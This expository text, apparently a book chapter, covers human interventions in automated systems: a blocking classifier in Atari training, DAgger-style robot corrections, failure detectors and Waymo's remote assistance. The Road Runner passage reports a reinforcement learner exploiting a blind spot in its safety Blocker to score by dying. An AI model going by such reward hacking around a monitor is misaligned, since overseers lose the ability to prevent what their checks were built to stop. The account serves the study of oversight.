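| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | no clear change |

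Each row compares the agent's chats with similar ones that a person handled from the start. (Wang and colleagues give somewhat different percentages for duration because they treat changes in log duration as percentage changes, whereas the table converts them.) An average chat on the platform lasted 7.7 minutes, so a technical hand-over would add about a minute and a half, and one with an unhappy customer would add nearly four minutes. Workers typically had three chats open at once, so the extra paid time was smaller than this extra elapsed time.

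The agent still shortened eligible chats by about 15% overall, but it lowered their ratings by 0.41 points. Workers who had its help got slightly better ratings on their other chats, apparently because they could pay more attention to those chats.

The row for unhappy customers probably exaggerates the harm. The algorithm selected those chats because the customer was annoyed, and some of those customers would have been annoyed with a human too. The matching covered the type of request, the customer and the worker, but it couldn't identify which customers in the comparison group would have lost their temper. Selection is a harder explanation to make for the much lower ratings of chats that the agent finished alone, since these were presumably the easiest requests and the customers didn't come back more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's manner lowered those ratings.

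Workers also put less effort into the chats with unhappy customers, sending about nine messages after taking over instead of ten and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as lost causes, since the algorithm usually alerted them late. Pay may have mattered too, because workers earned the same for each of these chats however long they spent on it after taking over. The trial predates current models, which should need human help less often, but a late alert would still leave a person with an angry customer. Timing matters even more when a person takes over from a robot, because the robot may be about to drop something.

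## Learning from human interventions

An *intervention* is a human act that blocks, replaces or corrects what a policy was about to do. It can prevent an accident and, if recorded, serve as a training example. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used interventions to try to train software without a single catastrophe. This is hard in *reinforcement learning*, where software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, because the software normally learns that an action is disastrous by trying it.

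### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

The researchers chose three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the human supervisor needed no skill at the games.

The training had five steps:

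1. The learning program proposes an action. A person watching a slowed-down game lets it through or replaces it with a safe one.
2. If the person blocks the action, the program gets a penalty in place of the game's reward.
3. The software saves each screen and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
4. After about four and a half hours, the researchers pause the game and train a classifier, called the Blocker, to reproduce the person's decisions. They set it to block even doubtful actions, because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block.
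5. The Blocker replaces the person, and the program trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without supervision, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on programs it hadn't been trained with, including one rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Supervision went worse in Road Runner, where a program can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, though, the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. The Blocker probably failed to block this because the corner looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20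 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths then fell to one in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without supervision.

Saunders and colleagues also tested programs that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them, and these programs never stopped. In Pong, the cause seems to have been *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. Even after a program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept drifting, from one in a billion to as high as 30%. A program that hasn't made a mistake for a long time may therefore still need the Blocker.

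### Why safer software costs more to supervise

The Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophes to learn from, and somebody has to watch until the program has attempted that many. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time, C, as

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time a person needs to judge one action, ρ is the number of actions they see for each catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples required. Suppose a person takes one second per action and the Blocker needs ten examples. If one action in 20 is catastrophic, the job takes 1 × 20 × 10 = 200 seconds. If one in 2,000 is, it takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

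In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per action, one action in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 examples of catastrophes, so collecting them took about four and a half hours. Once the program had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 actions. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break.

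So a safer program takes more human time to supervise, at least until the Blocker is ready. The researchers suggest training the program to look for catastrophes early on, perhaps in a simulator. They also suggest calling the person only when the program is near danger or somewhere unfamiliar. This would save a lot of time, but it requires software that detects every new kind of danger.

### DAgger

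Blocking prevents the worst actions but doesn't teach a robot to do a job well. *Imitation learning* teaches the job by training a policy to copy an expert's demonstrations. Its weakness is that good demonstrations contain few mistakes. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane never shows a car how to get back from the verge, so a small steering error can take the car somewhere its training didn't cover, where it is likely to make a larger error.

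Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell addressed this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner practises, and the expert labels the situations it gets into with the action they would have taken. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that controls the learner in round t as

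π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t

where π* is the expert's policy, π̂_t is the learned one, and β_t is the expert's share of control. The software adds the newly labelled situations to all the earlier ones, D, and trains the next policy on the whole collection:

π̂_(t+1) = the policy π that minimizes Σ ℓ(π(s), π*(s)), summed over every situation s in D

The function ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. After a few rounds, the dataset includes examples from the verge as well as the middle of the lane.

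Ross and his co-authors tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert. The planner can label any number of situations, but a person finds it tedious and somewhat unnatural to say what they would have done at every moment of a drive they weren't controlling. *Human-gated* DAgger, or HG-DAgger, requires less work from the person, who watches, takes over when the robot does badly, and then hands control back. In *robot-gated* versions, the software decides when to call the person, who can do something else in the meantime.

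### A few people and a hundred robots

With many robots, several may need help at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to share a small group of people among a fleet of robots that all run the same policy, so a correction to one robot becomes training data for all of them.

At every time step, the software gives each robot a priority score and ranks the fleet. Anyone already helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people don't keep switching between robots. The software sends each free person to the highest-ranked robot without a helper, but it sends no one to a robot with a score of zero, even if people are idle.

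The researchers' own scoring rule, C.U.R., puts robots that are stuck first, then those whose policy is uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. In the simulations, uncertainty is how much the actions proposed by several copies of the policy, trained on different parts of the data, disagree. Suppose two people look after five robots. One person is halfway through helping robot A and stays there. Robot B has dropped its cube, the policy copies disagree about what robot C should do, robot D has an estimated 70% chance of dropping its cube, and robot E is working normally. The second person goes to B, then C, then D, unless the ranking changes. Early in training, C.U.R. leaves stuck robots where they are, because a poor policy would soon get stuck again and people's time is better spent showing robots what to do.

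Hoque and colleagues measure success by *return on human effort*:

ROHE = E[(M/N) × Σ r_t / (1 + Σ h_t)]

E is the expected value, M is the number of people and N is the number of robots. r_t is the fleet's total reward at step t, and h_t is the number of people helping at that step. (The paper expresses h_t as the squared norm of a matrix of zeros and ones that records who is helping which robot, which equals this number.) The 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps.

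Suppose two people and four robots complete 30 tasks with 14 units of help. The return is 2/4 × 30/15 = 1. If people are assigned differently, the fleet completes 36 tasks but uses 23 units of help. The return falls to 2/4 × 36/24 = 0.75 because the six extra tasks took nine more units of help.

The measure counts only time spent helping, so it leaves out the time people spend waiting for a call, though Legion had to pay them. Because M is in the numerator, doubling the staff would also double the score, even if the tasks done and the help given stayed the same. The measure can compare two ways of assigning the same team, but it is a poor guide to how many people to hire.

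Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors, with fully trained programs acting as the supervisors. C.U.R. completed the most tasks during training in all three environments, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. The researchers then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, helping only robots that got stuck.

| How supervisors were assigned in training | Tasks done: walking humanoid | Tasks done: four-legged robot | Tasks done: robot hand |
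|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing stuck robots only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| At random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Most uncertain robots first | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Expert program in control throughout | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The policy in the first row learned only from demonstrations, including extra ones to match the expert time that C.U.R. used. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an hour of corrections can teach a robot far more than another hour of demonstrations. The evidence for ranking the robots is weaker. With about as much help as C.U.R., random assignment produced a better policy for the hand and one about as good for the humanoid, where the difference is within the variation between runs.

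In a small physical test, two of the researchers supervised four robot arms that pushed a cube around a board. C.U.R. came out ahead on every measure, but only slightly. One reason may be that people, unlike the simulated supervisors, don't always do the same thing. If a cube can go around the board either way, people will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. The arms had only four possible pushes, and the software measured uncertainty by how evenly a single policy spread its probability among them. A policy that has learned from both choices will look uncertain, so the software may request help that the robot doesn't need.

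Real supervisors would also do worse than the simulated ones, which understood each robot's situation instantly and switched between robots without delay. With 100 simulated robots, 50 supervisors did hardly better than 25, while a single supervisor spent all its time freeing stuck robots and still fell behind.

### Corrections combined with practice

A robot that only copies corrections can become about as good as the people who give them, but not much better. Most of the stronger recent systems therefore combine corrections with reinforcement learning, so the robot also improves through its own attempts.

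*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robots with the help of human interventions. A person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and steers it with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. The software keeps the human demonstrations and corrections in one store, and everything that happens in training, including the corrections, in another. Each batch of training data draws equally on the two stores, so a few minutes of correction can have a large effect.

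Across 12 skills, such as inserting a memory card into a computer, the robots succeeded in every test. Policies that imitated the same amount of human data succeeded 49.7% of the time and averaged 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for the robots. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every skill except fitting a timing belt, which took 6. Luo and colleagues report that operators intervened often at first and less as the robot improved. An operator still had to be there to notice problems, so the hours of training are a better measure of human effort than the number of corrections. Luo and colleagues also warn against long corrections that finish the job for the robot, because the software then overestimates how well it was doing.

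Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used a similar combination on longer jobs. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second model estimates how far the robot is from finishing. The software labels an action "positive" if it improved that estimate by more than a set amount and "negative" otherwise, but it always labels human corrections "positive". It then trains the robot's model on both kinds of action. When the robot is working, its model always receives the "positive" label, which makes it produce the kind of action that led to progress.

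The robots made more than twice as many espressos per hour and folded more than twice as many varied laundry items, and their failure rate roughly halved. For box assembly, they trained in two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with an expert ready to step in. If each supervised attempt took ten minutes, the limit for a successful box, the 360 attempts in each round would take 60 hours. After both rounds, the robots' output had doubled, and they folded and labelled about 90% of boxes in time.

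Some tasks needed no corrections. Robots folding T-shirts improved their output by 50% using only their own attempts and people's judgements of whether each attempt had succeeded. Amin and colleagues conclude that corrections are good for fixing large mistakes, but that even experts can't give them consistently or use them to teach a robot to work faster.

Results from fleets point the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 robots that restocked shelves, made tea and packed shoes, among other jobs. Reinforcement learning on recorded data first raised its average score from 76% to 88%. Four hours of work by the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours, then raised it to 95%. HG-DAgger started from the 76% policy and reached 85% with a similar amount of robot time, but on tea-making it scored slightly below the policy it started from. Wang and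 colleagues suspect that people's corrections were too inconsistent. (The scores for long jobs give partial credit for completed steps, so 95% isn't the share of perfect runs.)

The four hours don't include most of the human work. Before the run, people recorded 337 hours of demonstrations and another 188 hours of deliberately exploring how the tasks could go wrong. The paper doesn't report how long operators spent intervening during the run.

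*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports the strongest result so far, using up to 96 robots on five tasks, including folding clothes and packing a phone into its box. Policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. HG-DAgger raised this to 81.0%, almost the same as the 80.6% achieved by six people operating the robots remotely. The robots then reached 97.3% by learning from one another, without further human corrections.

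The software uses failures to choose which successes to train on more often. When a robot fails, it takes up to three seconds of the robot's camera images and joint positions from shortly before the attempt ended. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trains the policy more often on what those robots did next. For example, if one robot jams a charger against the edge of the box, the policy trains more on attempts in which another robot lined the charger up properly. In a test with 16 robots, switching off this search lowered the success rate at phone packing from 86.7% to 64.2%.

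More robots didn't always make corrections more useful. As the fleet grew, success with HG-DAgger levelled off on two tasks and fell on a third, possibly because the operators couldn't keep up. Learning from the fleet's own attempts raised success more steadily, to 98.3% on phone packing with 96 robots. But it needed a large fleet, since with only eight robots the policy got worse on two tasks. People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and reset the scene for the next one.

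### Robots that fail without calling for help

In a robot-gated system, a robot asks for help only when its software detects a problem. If the software misses the problem, the robot fails without getting help. A person watching may notice, but Hoque and colleagues point out that people get tired and can't concentrate on many robots at once.

Human supervisors don't always intervene at the right time or do the right thing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to intervene after the robot had stopped making progress, and their corrections were often inefficient. The human action was better than the robot's chosen action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. This is a reason to treat corrections as hints, as *Q-OIL* does, and Physical Intelligence's practice of marking every correction as positive seems optimistic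 given these results.

Software often decides when to request help by measuring uncertainty or how unfamiliar the scene looks. *EqC* (2026) argues that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to measure, because a good policy may cope with a new tablecloth and still drop a cup on a familiar table. Uncertainty has a similar weakness, since a robot may show no hesitation as it reaches for the wrong cup. *Body and Soul* (2026) found that robots had chosen the wrong target in 24% of failures and had lost track of the order of steps or their progress in another 19%.

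One remedy is to train a detector on the policy's internal signals. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its detector was over 20% more accurate than the best earlier method, which checked whether a robot's successive plans were consistent. But good results in simulation may not carry over to real robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) measures detectors by the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every detector scored 1.00 on one set of simulated tasks, but on a physical robot, one version scored 0.70 on a stove task and 0.60 on a cup task.

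The researchers think the detector scored lower on the physical robot because the operator intervened so quickly. In simulation, a failing robot carried on until time ran out, so about 65% of each recording showed the failure. On the physical robot, the operator stopped it after about two seconds. The researchers had recorded only 11 and 14 failures on the physical robot, but the small sample alone doesn't seem to explain the lower scores, because the same kind of detector typically scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with equally few simulated failures. Quick interventions protect the equipment, but they also remove the examples a detector needs to replace the operator.

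Alarms can also come too late to help. In two sets of simulated tasks, one detector gave 29–38% of its alarms before the failure began, and another gave 7–21%. Even an early alarm may not help. *Body and Soul* cites a 2026 study in which Soddy and colleagues predicted failures early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably improved the robot's chances of success.

Another approach is to monitor the robot with a separate model. *Body and Soul* uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to check from the camera whether the current step is making progress. This could catch the robot reaching for the wrong cup, since the check doesn't depend on the policy's own confidence. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) notes that such models add computing time, and that labelling failures to train detectors can use up some of the human effort the detectors are supposed to save.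 It tries to avoid both problems by reusing the policy's existing features and the feedback from past interventions.

The software can also learn when human help is useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains an exploring robot's alert system on how much progress followed earlier interventions and how well the robot was doing alone. If people have rarely been able to free a robot from thick rubble, the system can learn not to call them there. In tests with simulated and physical robots, the system improved performance and reduced the operators' workload. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to give control back, with a person as a last resort. The agent's job is close to the Blocker's, and it could have the same kind of blind spots.

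Rare failures make all of these systems harder to run, as they did in Pong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful tasks. If robots fail at one task in ten, 1,000 tasks produce 80 useful calls to the operator, 45 false alarms and 20 missed failures. If the robots improve until they fail at one task in a hundred, 1,000 tasks produce 8 useful calls, about 50 false alarms and 2 missed failures. Only about one call in seven then reports a real failure, and an operator who has learned to expect false alarms may be slow to respond to it.

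Checking some robots at random would reveal a few of the silent failures and let the operators estimate how many they were missing. Random assignment did surprisingly well in Fleet-DAgger's simulations, perhaps because it sometimes sent help to robots that the scoring rules would have passed over. Most of these robots can stop and wait for someone to answer, but a driverless taxi that stops may block a junction.

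## Remote staff advising driverless taxis

When a driverless taxi can't interpret a scene, its software can send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has these assistants on duty in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Any assistant with the right training may take the next question, so together they form a crowd, though a small and carefully vetted one.

In *remote assistance*, a distant person advises a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving, whereas in *remote driving* the person steers, accelerates and brakes. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) cites industry guidelines from 2023 that separate the two. Under these guidelines, remote assistants may offer information or suggestions, but the vehicle alone decides how to act on them safely.

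### One question, step by step

Waymo described its system in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. A request for help goes through five steps:

1. The car's software meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may ask even when it is confident enough to go on.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free assistant who has qualified to answer that type.
3. The car stays in charge of its driving while its software keeps working on the problem. In the "vast majority" of cases, the software finds its own answer before the assistant replies.
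4. Otherwise, the assistant's reply arrives, on average within seconds of the request.
5. The planner checks the reply against what the sensors now detect, and then follows it, delays it or rejects it. The assistant returns to the pool.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is empty or clean. Others require the assistant to suggest a path around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's videos, the car's planner waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

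A senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that assistants don't watch the cars continuously. This lets a few people support a large fleet, but a car won't request help if it is confident in a wrong decision. Robots that decide for themselves when to call for help have the same problem.

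### Advice and remote driving

Tesla's staff can do more than advise. Tesla told Markey that its staff can change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and drive it themselves as a last resort. They can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software allows it, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

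Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specialist can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

Delay matters more to a remote driver than to an adviser. If video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the driver and a command takes another 150 to return, the car travels 1.3 metres during those delays at 10 mph and nearly 5 metres at 35 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time.

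Waymo reports median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Even the longer delay adds only half a second, round trip, to an exchange that takes several seconds, and the car handles its own braking throughout. Legion's 0.85-second delay mattered more because its workers were steering.

### Forty-three cars per person

On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. Each week, its cars were driving more than four million miles and giving more than 400,000 rides. That is about 340 miles and 34 rides an hour for each assistant on duty.

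Seventy staff are at work at any one time, so the total workforce must be larger. Filling 70 seats around the clock would take at least 294 people working 40 hours a week, without allowing for holidays or illness.

*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer count of assistants, so the current ratio of assistants to cars is unknown.

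### What the companies wouldn't tell the Senate

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, states that all seven refused to disclose how often those staff intervene.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well its software drives. May Mobility wrote that its rate was changing too quickly and that companies' figures weren't comparable. Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies", and Tesla left the question out of its published answers.

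Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. As Waymo says, a bare count could mislead, because its cars also send requests when they could have continued alone. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan. That figure would largely address the objection, and Waymo withheld it too. Without these numbers, outsiders can't calculate how much human help a ride requires or check Waymo's claim that requests per mile have fallen materially.

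Motional came closest to giving a number. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Total interactions would have fallen by nearly 90% if the number of other requests had stayed constant, but not at all if it had grown about ninefold, perhaps because the cars were driving in harder places.

The companies were more forthcoming about delays and about whether staff can drive.

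| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Usual one-way delay | Worst case, if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | – |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | – |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given | – |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – |
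| Zoox | No | – | 333 ms |

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, but warn that slow advice could be fatal in an emergency. The companies reply that their cars don't depend on assistants to avoid collisions. The companies have the better argument, because a person who needs several seconds to answer couldn't prevent a collision even over a connection with no delay.

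Waymo was also the only company with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules of the places where the cars drive.

When the report came out on 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, to investigate. He was also working on a bill to set standards for where assistants are located, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting.

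All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo declined to describe any incidents in which remote assistance had played a part. The NTSB published an account of one such incident two weeks after Waymo's letter.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

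Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside the Waymo. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

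The NTSB hasn't explained why the software accepted the answer, but a likely reason is that a planner can reject advice only on grounds it can check for itself. If an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is about to cross, the sensors can detect the cyclist. In Austin, the lane ahead was apparently clear, and the reason to wait was the meaning of the lights and stop arms, which the software had asked the assistant about. A check for obstacles would not have caught the mistake, just as a budget critic in LLM-Modulo can't catch an outdated hotel price.

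The planner could still treat an answer as evidence, not as fact. Suppose the software was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. A "no" would reduce the odds that the signals were active from 9:1 to about 0.47:1 (9 × 0.05/0.95), or a probability of 32%. The car should stay put, because a one-in-three chance of illegally passing children as they board is far too high. Even if the software had started at 50%, a "no" would leave a 5% chance that the signals were active. Waymo's letter doesn't explain how its planner weighs an answer against its own estimate.

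Getting a second opinion would also have been easy, since the car had already stopped. Suppose each assistant wrongly judges an active school bus safe to pass 2% of the time. If their errors were independent, requiring two assistants to agree before the car moved would cut the risk to 0.04%. The improvement would be smaller if a poor camera view misled both.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation looks promising, because the assistant was in Michigan and both the bus and the Waymo were standing still. Time pressure is another possibility, since Waymo assesses assistants on handling time as well as correctness, but no published evidence shows that this one was hurrying.

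The NTSB's account is preliminary and, as of September 2026, gave no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Audacy reports that the board is also examining a similar 25 March incident in Austin.

The Austin car was supposed to have a fix for this problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because a software fault could make them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping for it. Waymo said it finished updating them on 17 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether the update worked, because most of the known violations came after it. The review covers 2,895 vehicles. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

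The number of those violations that involved an assistant isn't public. On 12 January the software stopped the car, which moved again only after a person gave the wrong answer, so a better bus detector alone might not have been enough. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026).

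### When many cars ask at once

A correct answer can also come too late. Waymo keeps its request rate secret, so the following figures are invented. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each asks one question every two hours, and each question takes an assistant one minute. The average number of busy assistants is

3,000 cars × 0.5 questions per hour × 1/60 hour = 25

If the cars' questions arose independently, the number in progress would average 25, with a standard deviation of about √25, or 5. Seventy assistants would be nine standard deviations above that average, so a queue would almost never form.

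A flood or a power cut makes many cars request help at the same time. If it triples the number of requests, Waymo needs 75 assistants but has 70. Even this small shortage makes the queue grow for as long as it lasts.

| Questions compared with normal | Questions per hour | Assistants needed | Queue after one hour | Wait for a new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,500 | 25 | None | None |
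| Double | 3,000 | 50 | None | Almost none |
| Triple | 4,500 | 75 | 300 | 4 minutes |
| Four times | 6,000 | 100 | 1,800 | 26 minutes |

Sharing assistants among cars therefore depends on independence, much as majority voting does.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

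The Voice of San Francisco, citing Waymo's data, reports 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 of Waymo's cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes these as stops of two minutes or more.

The invented rates illustrate how a blackout in one city could overwhelm staff who serve the whole fleet. If 800 cars were in the blackout area at once and the other 2,200 kept sending requests at the normal rate, those 2,200 would occupy about 18 assistants and leave 52 for San Francisco. The 52 could answer about 3,100 one-minute requests an hour, so a queue would form once the cars in the area averaged more than about four requests an hour each. A taxi that sent a request at every junction with failed traffic lights could send four in a few minutes.

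Stalled cars can also make the jam worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Ranking robots by need, as Fleet-DAgger does, would help only if the ranking accounted for which cars were blocking others.

The surge also affected Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law now requires operators to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds.

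Accounts differ on how much work the city had to do. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The head of the emergency department complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems broadly right, although the software's requests for confirmation created the demand for advice. Waymo later told Markey that its cars keep control of the driving while they wait for advice. In San Francisco, the cars often stood still at junctions while they waited, which may protect the passenger but can also delay an ambulance.

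Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but wouldn't say how many people it had added. When remote staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, are overloaded, the company can call in more people, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available.

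Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. When assistants are idle, an extra check causes little delay, but during a surge it holds up every car behind it in the queue. TurKontrol requests another vote only when the expected benefit exceeds the vote's fixed price. A planner for taxis would need a threshold that rose with the length of the queue. Cars would then request fewer checks in a crisis, when the streets may be least like those they trained on.

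### Planning for a larger fleet

Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, it would need about 467 assistants on duty. To manage with 70, it would have to cut the time assistants spend on each car by 85%.

Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, so it may need far fewer people than that on an ordinary day. Assistants' answers can help lower the rate. Motional, for example, can use the path plans its staff have reviewed as training data, much as robots learn from corrections.

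But fewer routine questions could leave a company less prepared for a surge. Suppose 20,000 cars each ask one question every 20 hours, and each question takes an assistant one minute. Seventeen assistants could handle the normal load. If a blackout makes 3,000 cars in one city ask every ten minutes, those cars alone need 300 assistants. To prepare, a company could employ extra assistants who are idle almost all the time, train other staff to step in, or plan to take cars off the road before the queue builds up.

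## Automating parts of the engineering cycle

A robotaxi company that wants its cars to send people fewer questions has to improve the cars' software. Engineers do this in a repeating cycle in which they collect data, label it, train a model on it, test the model, find out why it fails and fix the problem. Computers have always done the training, but software now does part of every other step too.

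| Step | Typical work for software | Typical work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Search for examples that the current model gets wrong | Decide what the data should cover |
| Label | Propose labels and check the easy ones | Correct the hard ones |
| Train | Adjust the model to fit the labels | Set the goal and the budget |
| Test | Run the tests and add up the scores | Write the tests and judge work that has no single right answer |
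| Find the fault | Rerun the system with one part changed | Supply the corrected part and judge the result |
| Repair | Propose changes and try them out | Decide which changes to keep |

The division of labour shifts with each cycle because a better model can do more of the work of producing its own training data.

### Labelling with the model's help

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user points at. It learns from *masks*, each marking the exact pixels that belong to one object. Masks are slow to draw by hand, taking about a minute and a half each in COCO, an older collection of labelled photographs.

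*Segment Anything* (2023) describes how Meta produced 1.1 billion masks in three stages. In the first, professional annotators clicked on an object and on the background around it, and the model drew a mask in their browser almost immediately. They could refine the mask with more clicks or correct its edges with a brush and eraser. Meta retrained the model six times during this stage. As the model improved, the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14, and the average number of masks per picture rose from 20 to 44.

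The annotators had started with the most prominent objects, so Meta next had the model fill in the objects it detected with high confidence and asked people to add the rest. The time per mask went back up to 34 seconds because the model had already handled the easy objects. Facebook's contractors were similarly left with M's hardest requests.

In the last stage, the model outlined objects without human help. The software laid a grid of 32 by 32 points over each picture and had the model outline whatever was at each point. A point on a shirt button could belong to the button, the shirt or the person, so the model could propose several masks for it. The software kept a mask only if the model gave it a high confidence score and the mask was *stable*, meaning that it hardly changed when the cut-off for including a pixel moved slightly. Then the software removed duplicates.

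| Stage | Who made the masks | Human time per mask | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | People clicked and the model drew | 34 s, falling to 14 s | 4.3 million |
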